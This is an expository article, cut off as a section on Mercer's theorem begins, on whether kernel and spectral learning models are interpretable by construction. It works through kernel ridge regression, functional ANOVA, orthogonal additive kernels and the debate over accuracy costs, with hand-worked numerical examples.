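# Interpretability by construction in kernel and spectral learning models, and its cost in accuracy

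## Kernel models and what it means to read one

Kernel methods predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. Spectral methods, which share much of their mathematics, write a function as a weighted sum of separate components, such as frequencies. Models of both kinds have an explicit formula, which researchers often count as an advantage over neural networks. In *Operator-Based Machine Intelligence*, Kiruluta, Lemos and Burity (2025) say that neural networks often need extra machinery to be interpretable, while models built in a Hilbert space (a vector space, possibly infinite-dimensional, in which lengths and angles are defined) are interpretable "by construction". A model is interpretable by construction if its own formula is the explanation, so explaining it requires no approximation after training.

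Such a claim leaves open what a person can learn from the formula and whether readable models predict as well as unreadable ones. One version of a kernel method may be accurate and another readable, and general praise for the method tends to hide this difference.

### From linear regression to kernels

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. An analyst can use the same method to fit a curve by adding features computed from the inputs, such as x². Ridge regression adds a penalty on the size of the weights, which limits how much the model fits noise when there are many features.

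A kernel makes it possible to do this without writing the features down. The function k(x, x') scores the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of their features, which is the sum of the products of matching features. For example, k(x, x') = (1 + xx')² expands to 1 + 2xx' + x²x'², which is the inner product of the lists (1, √2x, x²) and (1, √2x', x'²). The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x')²) equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It corresponds to infinitely many features.

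*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) defines a kernel as a symmetric function k such that, for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative. There are kernels for strings, graphs and molecules as well as for numbers.

Each kernel has exactly one reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that it can represent. Fixing one argument of the kernel at a point z gives a function k(·, z), which for the Gaussian kernel is a bump centred on z. The RKHS contains all weighted sums of such functions and their limits. Its norm measures complexity, so among functions of similar size, those that vary more sharply have larger norms. For a sum with weights cᵢ, the squared norm is the double sum in the condition above. The space is called "reproducing" because the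 value f(x) equals the inner product of f with k(·, x), a property that most of the theory relies on.

Kernel ridge regression is least-squares fitting in this space. It selects the function f that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + ρ‖f‖²

where the yᵢ are the training labels and ρ, the ridge, sets the price of complexity. With the kernel k(x, x') = xx' this is ordinary ridge regression without an intercept. (Kanagawa and colleagues average the squared errors instead of adding them up, so their penalty constant is ρ divided by the number of examples.)

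The search runs over a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, yet the answer always has a finite form. By the representer theorem, the minimiser is

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

with one coefficient for each training example. The reason is short. Split any candidate function into a part made of bumps centred on the training points and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder's value at a training point xᵢ is its inner product with k(·, xᵢ), which is zero. So the remainder changes no prediction on the training data and cannot reduce the error there. By Pythagoras it does add to the norm. Dropping it therefore always lowers the total.

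This argument does not require squared error. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states the theorem for any loss that depends on the function only through its values at the training points, combined with a penalty on the norm. The penalty must increase strictly with the norm. *Kernel methods in machine learning* notes that if the penalty is only non-decreasing, some minimisers may lack the finite form, but there is always one that has it.

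The same formula also follows from a probabilistic model, the Gaussian process (GP). A GP is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, with covariances given by the kernel. Suppose the process has mean zero and the labels are its values plus independent normal noise. Kanagawa and colleagues show that the mean function after conditioning on the labels is then the kernel ridge fit whose ridge equals the noise variance. The GP also gives a variance for each prediction, but reading the prediction itself is the same problem in both methods.

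### An example with two training points

Let the training inputs be 0 and 1, with labels 0 and 1, and use the Gaussian kernel above with ridge 0.1. The similarity of the two inputs is exp(−1), or about 0.368. The coefficients solve two linear equations:

1.1α₁ + 0.368α₂ = 0

0.368α₁ + 1.1α₂ = 1

The solution is α₁ ≈ −0.34 and α₂ ≈ 1.02. At x = 0.5, halfway between the two examples, the similarity to each is about 0.78, so the prediction is −0.27 + 0.80, or about 0.53. If we treat the model as a GP with noise variance 0.1, the function's value there has a standard deviation of about 0.42.

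Each coefficient in the sum equals the training residual, yᵢ − f(xᵢ), divided by the ridge. A large coefficient therefore marks an example that the model still fails to fit closely, and its size does not depend on how much the example resembles the new case. This means the sum cannot be read as a vote in which each training example contributes its own label, weighted by its similarity to the new case. The example at 0 has label 0 and would add nothing to such a vote, but its coefficient is negative, so it subtracts 0.27. This corrects for the bump centred on 1, which spreads as far as 0 and on its own would put the prediction there at 0.38. The correction brings the fit at 0 down to 0.03.

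Nor does a term in the sum measure what would happen without the example. Refit the model on the point at 1 alone, and the prediction at 0.5 rises from 0.53 to 0.71. That is a change of 0.18, while the deleted example's term was 0.27. The same prediction can also be written as 0.53 times the first label plus 0.53 times the second, and on that accounting the example at 0 contributes nothing at all. All of these figures are exact up to rounding. They answer different questions, and the formula does not indicate which one a reader has in mind. (Some kernel methods do predict with true weighted averages of training labels, and for them the voting picture holds. Kernel ridge regression is not among them: the two label weights here add up to 1.06.)

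Anyone can work this out by hand with two examples. With ten thousand, the formula has ten thousand terms, many of which cancel one another, so it may be unreadable even though it is explicit. *Kernel methods in machine learning* notes that the number of terms is often too large in practice, even when it is finite.

### Three meanings of transparency

The most useful vocabulary for this gap comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton argued that papers were calling models interpretable without defining the word, and distinguished three kinds of transparency.

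A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns properties of the training procedure, such as whether it provably converges and whether its solution is unique. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) instead applies the term to the procedure that generates an output, and gives the k-nearest-neighbour method as an example because anyone can follow the rule "find the most similar case and copy its class".

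Kernel ridge regression does very well on algorithmic transparency in either sense. For any positive ridge, the solution is unique and can be computed by solving a set of linear equations. The model is no longer simulatable once the training set has more than a handful of examples. It is partly decomposable. Each coefficient has a precise meaning as a scaled residual, but that meaning depends on every other training example. The similarity score is intuitive only if the inputs are intuitive and a single distance over all of them makes sense to the reader.

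The same applies to other kinds of model. Lipton argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable, because people cannot follow any of them once they are large enough. Even a small linear model can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include indicators of old age or infancy.

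The literature also disagrees about how the three kinds relate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests them, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions do not require this, because a reader can step through a three-line rule on anonymised inputs without knowing what any input means. The properties can be at least partly measured, though most claims that kernel models are interpretable are not based on such measurements. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested simulatability by giving people formulas and asking multiple-choice questions about the output, and tested decomposability by asking how a formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval.

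### What a kernel model may expose

The whole formula is usually too long to take in, so a person has to work from a part or summary of it. There are four main options, and they require different kernels.

The most direct way to read a kernel model is through a list of influential training examples, which any kernel model can produce from its coefficients and similarities, subject to the warnings above. Many users would rather know the effects of the inputs, such as how predicted risk changes with age. A Gaussian kernel on twenty inputs combines them all into one distance, so its formula doesn't show the effect of any single input. With a sum of smaller kernels, each on one or two inputs, users can see these effects because the prediction splits into separate curves and surfaces (the functional ANOVA).

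Important directions are the combinations of inputs along which the predictions change most. Analysts find them from the gradients of the fitted function, which they can combine in a matrix called the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Finally, the model may expose the weights it places on spectral components, which are the kernel's eigenfunctions or particular frequencies. These weights are only as meaningful as the components they apply to. A climatologist can interpret a yearly cycle in a temperature record, but a doctor probably can't interpret the fortieth eigenfunction of a kernel on medical records.

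Anyone who claims that a kernel model is interpretable should therefore specify which of these it exposes. For example, a hospital that wants to know how blood pressure affects a risk score gets little help from a list of similar patients.

### Explanations added after training

Instead of reading a model's structure, one can use a separate method to explain the trained model's behaviour, which is called post hoc explanation. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs of the original model around one case. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory to divide a prediction among the input features. Lipton noted that post hoc methods are attractive because they work on opaque models without reducing predictive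 performance.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case against post-hoc explanations of black box models. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be equal to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user cannot tell in which cases.

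Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replied that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so an approximation can depend on race even if COMPAS does so only through those correlations. She proposed calling such approximations "summaries of predictions".

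The argument is sound about fidelity, but an explanation also has to be understandable. A kernel formula with ten thousand terms is faithful, yet a person can learn very little from it. Keeping only the five largest terms is also an approximation, with the same kind of risk. A summary can also be exact only in a narrow case. *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023) points out that SHAP is provably correct for models that add up one curve per input, which are the models that need it least. This result gives little assurance about models with many interactions. The same piece warns that additive models also become harder to read as interactions are added.

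A kernel model can be partly interpretable by construction and still need post hoc explanation. A Gaussian kernel model's prediction is a sum with one exact term for each training example, but a user who wants the effects of the input features needs a method such as SHAP, just as with a neural network.

### The dispute over cost

A widely reproduced chart suggests that readable models predict less accurately than others. If they predicted as well, there would be little reason to use anything else for important decisions. The chart comes from Gunning's 2016 presentation *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, given when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited proposals for a research programme on explainable AI. It plots prediction accuracy against explainability for families of models, from neural networks to decision trees. Three years later, Gunning and Aha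 wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that there seemed to be "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, with deep learning often the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees the reverse.

Rudin called it a myth that such a trade-off must exist, and criticized the chart. It was not based on data, its axes had no units, and it was unclear which algorithms it compared. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would prove nothing about interpretability. DARPA could easily answer part of this criticism, since Gunning's slides had marked the explainability axis "notional". But a chart without data cannot be evidence for the trade-off, and Gunning and Aha offered no measurements to support it.

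The chart's placement of kernel models shows the problem with its horizontal axis. Support vector machines are kernel classifiers with the same kind of formula as kernel ridge regression. Gunning and Aha list them as opaque, while *Explainable AI* (2021), a survey, lists them as transparent. Either label is defensible, depending on whether it refers to the training procedure or to a person trying to follow the sum. The chart also gives the whole family a single position, although a support vector machine with an additive kernel is far easier to read than one with a Gaussian kernel on all inputs.

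Rudin's positive claim was narrower than the word "myth" suggests, since it mainly concerned structured data with meaningful features. On such data, she found that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well after preprocessing. Her evidence came largely from practice. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains. This evidence is informative, but it comes from a single project and was reported by a participant.

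Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, restated the position more strongly. They found no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when one considers the full process of turning data into knowledge, in which people use what they learn from reading a model to fix the data. They also allowed that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, the use of few inputs or few rules, especially in extremely small models. This concession is larger than it looks because they also say that sparsity is usually part of what interpretability means for tabular data. They must therefore think that on most such problems a model can become sparse enough to read before the loss of accuracy matters. For images, sound and text, they grant that neural networks currently have the advantage, and the interpretable alternatives they recommend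 are also neural networks, so that part of their argument doesn't support kernel models.

Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, still hold the older view that accuracy and explainability generally move in opposite directions. The caption to their own diagram adds that simple models achieve competitive results on simpler problems, so their view is not so far from Rudin's. Both sides accept that interpretable models lose no accuracy on some problems. They disagree about how many of the problems people care about are of that kind, which only measurement can settle.

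### Accuracy cost and fair comparison

The accuracy cost is the loss in held-out performance from requiring a transparent structure, given the same data and tuning effort. Held-out performance is measured on examples not used in training or tuning. If a readable model has an error of 0.12 and an unrestricted model has an error of 0.10, the accuracy cost is 0.02. The cost can be negative, because a restriction that suits the problem keeps a model from fitting noise.

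A fair comparison uses the same training and test examples, performance measure and raw inputs for both models, with any extra preparation of the inputs disclosed and counted. Lipton observed that linear models often match deep networks only with heavily hand-engineered features, which lack the plain meaning of the raw inputs and make the linear model much less readable. The models should also date from about the same period, as Rudin's complaint about the 1984 decision tree implies.

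Tuning matters just as much. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods under one protocol, with four-fold cross-validation and a systematic search over settings. They warn that researchers who compare models while introducing a new one can unintentionally bias the results in its favour. Most papers on new kernel methods make this kind of comparison.

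The cleanest test of how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable changes only the model's structure, for example by fitting the same kernel method with and without the restriction to additive effects. Comparing an additive kernel model with a neural network still helps someone choose between them, but the two differ in much besides readability, so the difference in accuracy cannot be attributed to structure alone.

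This definition applies to a fixed dataset, so it omits what Rudin and colleagues expect to be the largest benefit of a readable model, which is helping people find errors in the data. Benchmarks almost never measure that benefit, and it needs separate evidence. The definition also requires that the model being scored is the one a person reads. If the benchmark score comes from a Gaussian kernel on all inputs and the curves come from an additive kernel, the score does not show how much accuracy is lost by using the additive kernel.

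## Mathematical results: splitting a prediction into effects of one or two inputs

The functional ANOVA is the mathematical basis for reading a model one or two inputs at a time. It takes its name from the analysis of variance, a standard method for attributing variation in experimental results to different factors, and it writes a function of d inputs as

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(x)

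Here f₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is a curve for one input (its main effect), and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs (their interaction). The remaining terms involve three or more inputs, up to all of them. If these terms are small, a person can plot nearly everything the model does.

This form alone does not determine the terms, because the last term could contain the whole function. For independent inputs, *ANOVA kernels and RKHS of zero mean functions for model-based sensitivity analysis* (Durrande, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard rule, which defines each term by averaging. The constant is the average of f over all inputs. The main effect of an input is the average of f at each value of that input, minus the constant. A pairwise interaction is the average of f at each pair of values, minus the constant and the two main effects. Higher-order terms follow the same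 pattern.

### The split worked by hand

Suppose f = x₁ + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average of f is 0.75. The average is 1.5 when x₁ is 1 and 0 when x₁ is 0, so the main effect of x₁ is 0.75 or −0.75. The average is 1 when x₂ is 1 and 0.5 when x₂ is 0, so the main effect of x₂ is 0.25 or −0.25. The interaction is what remains of f after subtracting its overall average and both main effects.

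| x₁ | x₂ | f | Constant | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every term except the constant averages to zero over each of its own inputs. With independent inputs, this makes different terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. Here the total variance of 0.6875 splits into 0.5625 for x₁, 0.0625 for x₂ and 0.0625 for the interaction. A term's Sobol index is its share of the total variance. The three indices here are about 82%, 9% and 9%.

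x₂ has a main effect even though the formula for f has no term in x₂ alone. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 1 when x₁ is 1 and nothing when x₁ is 0. The average increase is 0.5, which the functional ANOVA counts as a main effect. The shares also depend on the population. If x₂ equals 1 in 90% of cases instead of half, the same function has shares of about 95%, 2.4% and 2.4%. Wahba (2003), in *An Introduction to (Smoothing Spline) ANOVA Models in RKHS*, warns that the terms depend on the distributions used for averaging, and advises analysts to choose distributions that give the terms reasonable interpretations. A Sobol index therefore describes a function together with a population, and the same risk model may have different indices at a hospital with older patients.

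### Building the split into a kernel

An analyst can compute the functional ANOVA of any model after training, but this can require many integrals, because computing each interaction requires computing all the lower-order terms first. A kernel model can instead have the split built in. The statistician Grace Wahba recalls in *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment* (2013) that this idea came to her while she was listening to an account of how fitting a model to data on a grid amounts to a set of projections based on averages. She realised that the same approach should work for scattered observations and almost any kind of input, as long as one could define an average for each input.

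The algebra is short. Let E₁ be the operation of averaging a function over x₁, let E₂ do the same for x₂, and let I leave a function unchanged. Then

I = (E₁ + (I − E₁))(E₂ + (I − E₂)) = E₁E₂ + (I − E₁)E₂ + E₁(I − E₂) + (I − E₁)(I − E₂)

Applying the four products on the right to f gives the constant, the main effect of x₁, the main effect of x₂ and the interaction. With d inputs there are 2ᵈ products.

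Smoothing-spline ANOVA, which Wahba and others developed, does the same with spaces of functions. For each input, it combines the constants with an RKHS of curves that average to zero. The tensor product of these combined spaces splits into one space for each term, and each term can have its own smoothness penalty. *Effect-Wise Inference for Smoothing Spline ANOVA on Tensor-Product Sobolev Space* (2026) still uses this construction.

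Wahba describes a model that predicted the log-odds that a patient's diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, would progress. The model used curves for duration of diabetes and body mass index, an interaction between the two, and a straight line for glycosylated haemoglobin. In the fitted model, patients who had had diabetes longest were at lower risk. Wahba suggests that this was because the study included only people whose eyes were still in good condition, so those with the longest history may have been unusually resistant. The curve described the model exactly, but a reader who took it as the effect of having diabetes for longer would have been misled.

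The same construction is easy to state with kernels. If k₁ compares two cases only on their first input and k₂ only on their second, then k₁ + k₂ is a kernel for functions of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), and the product k₁k₂ is a kernel for interactions. The representer theorem gives a fitted function of the form

f(x) = Σ αⱼ [k₁(x₁, xⱼ₁) + k₂(x₂, xⱼ₂) + k₁(x₁, xⱼ₁)k₂(x₂, xⱼ₂)]

where xⱼ₁ and xⱼ₂ are the inputs of training example j. This separates into three sums with the same coefficients, and the first two are curves that one can plot. The number of training examples no longer matters for readability, because a curve made from ten thousand bumps is still a single curve.

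If f is purely additive, with no product term, its values at three corners of a rectangle determine the fourth, so f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0). This lets an additive model extrapolate. In *Additive Gaussian Processes*, Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011) trained one on an L-shaped region of a sum of two sine waves, and it correctly predicted a peak far from any training point. But if f isn't additive, the model can be certain and wrong. Binois and Wycoff (2022) note in *A survey on high-dimensional Gaussian process modeling with application to Bayesian optimization* that an additive GP can have zero variance at a point where the function hasn't been observed. For f = x₁ + x₁x₂, a noise-free additive GP trained on the other three corners would predict 1 at (1, 1) with zero variance, while the true value is 2.

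### Summing over every interaction

With 20 inputs there are more than a million possible terms. Smoothing-spline ANOVA gives each term its own weight, so analysts usually stop at pairs. Duvenaud and colleagues include interactions of every order by giving all terms of order n the same weight σₙ², so 20 inputs need only 20 such weights. If zᵢ is the similarity of two cases on input i, the kernel for pairs is σ₂² times the sum of all products zᵢzⱼ, the kernel for triples is σ₃² times the sum of all products of three, and so on. If the one-input kernels are Gaussian, the highest-order term is the ordinary Gaussian kernel on all the inputs. Depending on the weights, the model can therefore range from a purely additive one to one in which all the inputs interact at once.

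Nobody needs to list the products to add them up. Let eₙ be the sum of all products of n different similarities, with e₀ = 1, and let sₖ be the sum of their kth powers. The Newton-Girard formulae give each eₙ from the earlier ones:

eₙ = (1/n)(eₙ₋₁s₁ − eₙ₋₂s₂ + eₙ₋₃s₃ − …)

For three inputs with similarities 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the power sums are 1.7, 1.29 and 1.133. Then e₁ = 1.7, e₂ = (1.7 × 1.7 − 1.29)/2 = 0.8, and e₃ = (0.8 × 1.7 − 1.7 × 1.29 + 1.133)/3 = 0.1. Adding the products of each pair directly also gives e₂ = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. The number of operations grows with the square of the number of inputs, so 20 inputs take on the order of 400 operations for each pair of cases.

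This makes the kernel fast to evaluate, but it does not make a million terms readable. Solving for the coefficients also still takes the usual amount of computation, which grows with the cube of the number of examples. Wagner, Nestler and Stoll (2024), in *Fast Evaluation of Additive Kernels*, prefer to sum kernels over a limited number of groups of two or three inputs, partly because including every subset can give a model too much freedom.

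### Why the plain additive kernel has no unique reading

Duvenaud and colleagues interpreted each order weight σₙ² as an indication of how much of the function's variance comes from interactions of order n. On pumadyn, a simulated robot-arm dataset with eight inputs, 99.5% of the weight went to the eighth-order term. This suggested that the arm's behaviour depended on all eight inputs jointly, through an interaction that could not be plotted.

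Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022), in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, found that two main effects and one pairwise interaction account for more than 99% of the variance on the same problem, with no loss of accuracy. The apparent complexity came from how the kernel assigned variance to terms. This can happen through the length-scales, which set how quickly similarity falls as an input changes. If six of the eight inputs have very long length-scales, their similarities stay near 1 and barely change the product, so the "eighth-order" term is effectively a function of the other two inputs.

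Even without this effect, the terms of a plain additive kernel are not uniquely determined. Adding a constant to f₁ and subtracting it from f₂ leaves every prediction unchanged. An interaction term can also absorb a main effect, because a function of x₁ and x₂ can include a function of x₁ alone. For fixed kernel settings, kernel ridge regression has a unique solution, so it still returns exactly one set of terms. But this is the split with the smallest norm, which depends on the kernel's weights and length-scales as well as on the function.

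Lu and colleagues demonstrated the problem with data from

f = x₁² − 2x₂ + cos(3x₁)sin(5x₂)

with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1 and a small amount of noise. They fitted the plain additive model from nine random starting points and reached three different solutions. In one of them, the fitted interaction, averaged over x₂, showed the quadratic curve that belongs to x₁. Averaged over x₁, it showed the downward line that belongs to x₂. The separate curves for the two inputs had wide uncertainty bands because the model could not tell where their effects should go. In other solutions the main effects had picked up part of the interaction instead. A user who plotted the curves would have had no warning that another run could give different ones.

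The formula's three terms almost match its functional ANOVA decomposition. The average of cos(3x₁) over the interval is about 0.047 rather than zero, so the decomposition moves 0.047 sin(5x₂) from the interaction to the main effect of x₂. It also moves the average of x₁², one third, into the constant. The resulting Sobol indices are about 5% for x₁, 80% for x₂ and 15% for the interaction.

### The orthogonal additive kernel

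In an RKHS with the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck kernel (a common kernel for rough curves), constants belong to the space, so every term can contain one. Building each term only from functions that average to zero prevents this. Durrande and colleagues showed how to modify almost any one-input kernel so that its functions average to zero. Lu and colleagues combined this method with Duvenaud's weights and the Newton-Girard formulae to produce the orthogonal additive kernel (OAK).

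The derivation treats a one-input curve g as a draw from a GP with kernel k. Let p be the distribution of the input and let S be the average of g under p. Averaging is a linear operation, so S is a normal variable and is jointly normal with the values of g. The usual rule for conditioning normal variables then says that, once we know S = 0, the curve is still a GP, with kernel

k̃(x, x') = k(x, x') − m(x)m(x')/v

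Here m(x) is the average of k(x, s) over s, which is the covariance of g(x) with S, and v is the average of m, which is the variance of S. The average of k̃(x, x') over x is zero because the first term averages to m(x') and the subtracted term averages to v · m(x')/v, which is also m(x'). Every function that the kernel can represent therefore averages to zero too. Durrande and colleagues derived the same formula without probability, by projecting onto the functions in the RKHS that average to zero.

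For example, suppose an input is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the Gaussian kernel gives a similarity of 0.368 between the two values. Then m is 0.684 at both values and v is also 0.684, so the correction subtracts 0.684 everywhere. The constrained kernel is 0.316 for two cases with the same value and −0.316 for two cases with different values. It can therefore represent only functions that take opposite values at 0 and 1, such as the main effects of 0.75 and −0.75 in the worked example.

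For a Gaussian kernel with length-scale ℓ and a normally distributed input with mean 0 and variance δ², the averages have a closed form:

k̃(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²/2ℓ²) − [ℓ√(ℓ² + 2δ²)/(ℓ² + δ²)] exp(−(x² + x'²)/2(ℓ² + δ²))

Real inputs are rarely normally distributed, so Lu and colleagues first apply an invertible transformation to each continuous input to make it approximately normal. This does not change the Sobol indices. Where the transformation does not work well enough, they average over the observed values instead.

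OAK models an interaction between two inputs by multiplying their constrained kernels. The resulting term averages to zero over either input, so it cannot contain an effect of one input alone. The constant has its own term. On Lu and colleagues' test function, all nine runs now gave the same solution, with the right shapes and narrower uncertainty bands.

Reading the fitted model takes no further approximation. The coefficients αⱼ come from the same linear equations as in any kernel ridge regression. The main effect of input i and the interaction of inputs i and h are then

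fᵢ(xᵢ) = σ₁² Σ αⱼ k̃ᵢ(xᵢ, xⱼᵢ)

fᵢₕ(xᵢ, xₕ) = σ₂² Σ αⱼ k̃ᵢ(xᵢ, xⱼᵢ) k̃ₕ(xₕ, xⱼₕ)

where each sum runs over the training examples. The Sobol index follows almost as directly. Since each term averages to zero, its variance is the average of its square, and squaring the sum gives a double sum over pairs of examples j and r:

variance of fᵢ = σ₁⁴ ΣΣ αⱼαᵣ Mᵢ(j, r)

Here Mᵢ(j, r) is the average of k̃ᵢ(x, xⱼᵢ)k̃ᵢ(x, xᵣᵢ) over the distribution of input i. The formula for an interaction between inputs i and h uses σ₂⁴ and the product of Mᵢ(j, r) and Mₕ(j, r). These averages have exact formulas for Gaussian kernels with normal inputs and for categorical inputs. A term's Sobol index is its variance divided by the sum of the variances of all terms. The index is a share of the variance of the model's predictions, so the indices add up to 1 even if the model predicts badly.

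By default, Lu and colleagues' procedure drops every term with a share below 1% and predicts with the sum of the rest. A person therefore reads the same sum that is used for prediction, as interpretability by construction requires. A dataset on car fuel consumption with seven inputs has 127 possible terms, and one on radar signals has 41,448 even when each term is limited to four inputs. In both cases, a few terms were enough to reach full accuracy.

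OAK guarantees a unique split for a given function, but the data may support more than one function. Lu and colleagues also tried the constrained kernels in the older product form of Durrande and colleagues, which ties the weight of an interaction to the weights of its main effects. On a dataset of concrete samples, the two versions predicted about equally well, but OAK attributed 97% of the variance to main effects and 0.3% to three-way interactions, while the product form attributed 71% and 13%. Both splits are exact and unique for the function they describe, but a user who wants to know whether the ingredients of concrete interact would get a different answer from each.

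### What correlated inputs do to the reading

The variance accounting above assumes independent inputs. This assumption is often harmless in computer simulations, which Durrande and colleagues studied, because the analyst chooses the inputs and can vary them independently. *Effect Decomposition of Functional-Output Computer Experiments via Orthogonal Additive Gaussian Processes* (2025) extends OAK to simulations that output a whole curve, and keeps the assumption. In observational data, inputs such as age and blood pressure, or income and education, are correlated. Lu and colleagues list the independence assumption as a limitation of their work.

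The earlier example f = x₁ + x₁x₂ shows what goes wrong when the inputs agree 80% of the time. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 0.4, and the other two each have probability 0.1. Each input on its own is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the variance of f rises from 0.6875 to 0.89.

The averaging rule now mixes the two inputs' effects. When x₂ is 1, x₁ is usually 1 too, so the average of f is high mostly because of x₁. The rule gives x₂ a main effect of ±0.7, compared with ±0.25 when the inputs were independent, and gives x₁ ±0.9 instead of ±0.75. The variances of these two effects add to 1.30, more than the total variance of f.

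OAK avoids this error but has a less obvious one. It uses only each input's own distribution, so its terms are the functional ANOVA for a population in which the inputs are independent. Even if it has learned f exactly, it reports shares of 82%, 9% and 9% of a variance of 0.6875. The terms are correct as parts of the formula and still add up to the prediction, but the shares describe a hypothetical population in which the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are rare in the real data, make up half of all cases.

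### Generalized functional ANOVA

A definition of this split for dependent inputs has existed for some time. It requires only that each term be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own inputs, a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. The interaction of x₁ and x₂ therefore can't contain anything that a function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone could explain, but the two main effects may be correlated with each other. Until recently, there was no general formula for the terms.

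Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) give an exact decomposition for categorical inputs in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*. They build each term from functions whose values are 1, −1 or 0 divided by the probability of the inputs involved, and find the coefficients by solving a set of linear equations. Dividing by the probability makes each function average to zero over the population, because the probabilities cancel and the remaining 1s and −1s add up to zero.

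In the correlated example, the interaction must be proportional to 1/0.4 on the two common pairs and to −1/0.1 on the two rare ones. Matching the four values of f gives an interaction of 0.1 on the common pairs and −0.4 on the rare ones, with main effects of ±0.75 for x₁ and ±0.25 for x₂. The main effects have variances of 0.5625 and 0.0625, and the interaction has a variance of 0.04, which add up to 0.665. The remaining 0.225, about a quarter of the total variance, comes from the correlation between the two main effects and can't be assigned to either input alone. If the inputs disagreed 80% of the time instead, this shared part would be −0.225, and the variance of x₁'s main effect would be 128% of the total. Ranking inputs by Sobol index is much less meaningful in such cases, even if the indices are calculated exactly.

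The formula holds for any dependence between inputs, but the split is unique only if every combination of values can occur. Ferrere and colleagues give the example of two binary inputs that are always equal. The whole effect can be attributed to either input without changing the prediction in any case that occurs. They point out that this comes from the data, so it affects every additive model. Most categorical datasets have this problem to some degree. Their mushroom dataset has 22 inputs with about 10¹⁴ possible combinations, of which it contains 8,124. Main effects alone reproduced a trained classifier's output almost perfectly, but many other splits fit equally well. The method produced the simplest one because it tries main effects before interactions. On poker hands, where the outcome depends on how the cards combine, main effects captured only 0.3% of the variance of a neural network's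 predictions.

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to continuous inputs in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* by dividing products of polynomials by the density of the inputs involved. They prove that every function with finite variance has exactly one stable expansion in the resulting functions, and that grouping the expansion by inputs gives the terms of the generalized split. With independent inputs, this split is the ordinary functional ANOVA.

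The proof requires the joint density of the inputs to stay above some positive number throughout a box. Strong correlation tends to violate this condition. For example, a box covering children's ages and heights would include two-year-olds who are 1.8 metres tall, where the density is zero. The paper also has no theory yet of how accurately the terms can be estimated from a sample, but its experiment on California housing data gives some idea of the error. The experiment used a neural additive model, which is a sum of one-input curves, so an exact method would recover all of its variance from main effects. The paper's estimator recovered 94%.

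Both methods are post hoc, even where the mathematics is exact, because they query a trained model from outside. They could correctly split a Gaussian kernel model that uses all inputs into effects, but a selection of those effects small enough to read would only approximate the model.

A better definition also cannot replace missing data. If two inputs are identical in every training example and an additive model uses the same kernel for both, their curves will be equal, each with half of the effect, because the formulas treat the inputs alike. This even split affects predictions only for new cases in which the two inputs differ.

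## Mathematical results: reading a model through its spectral components

A spectral decomposition separates a model's behaviour by pattern, rather than by input as the functional ANOVA does. Nearly every commonly used kernel has such a decomposition, but its components are rarely as familiar as a yearly cycle.

### Mercer's theorem

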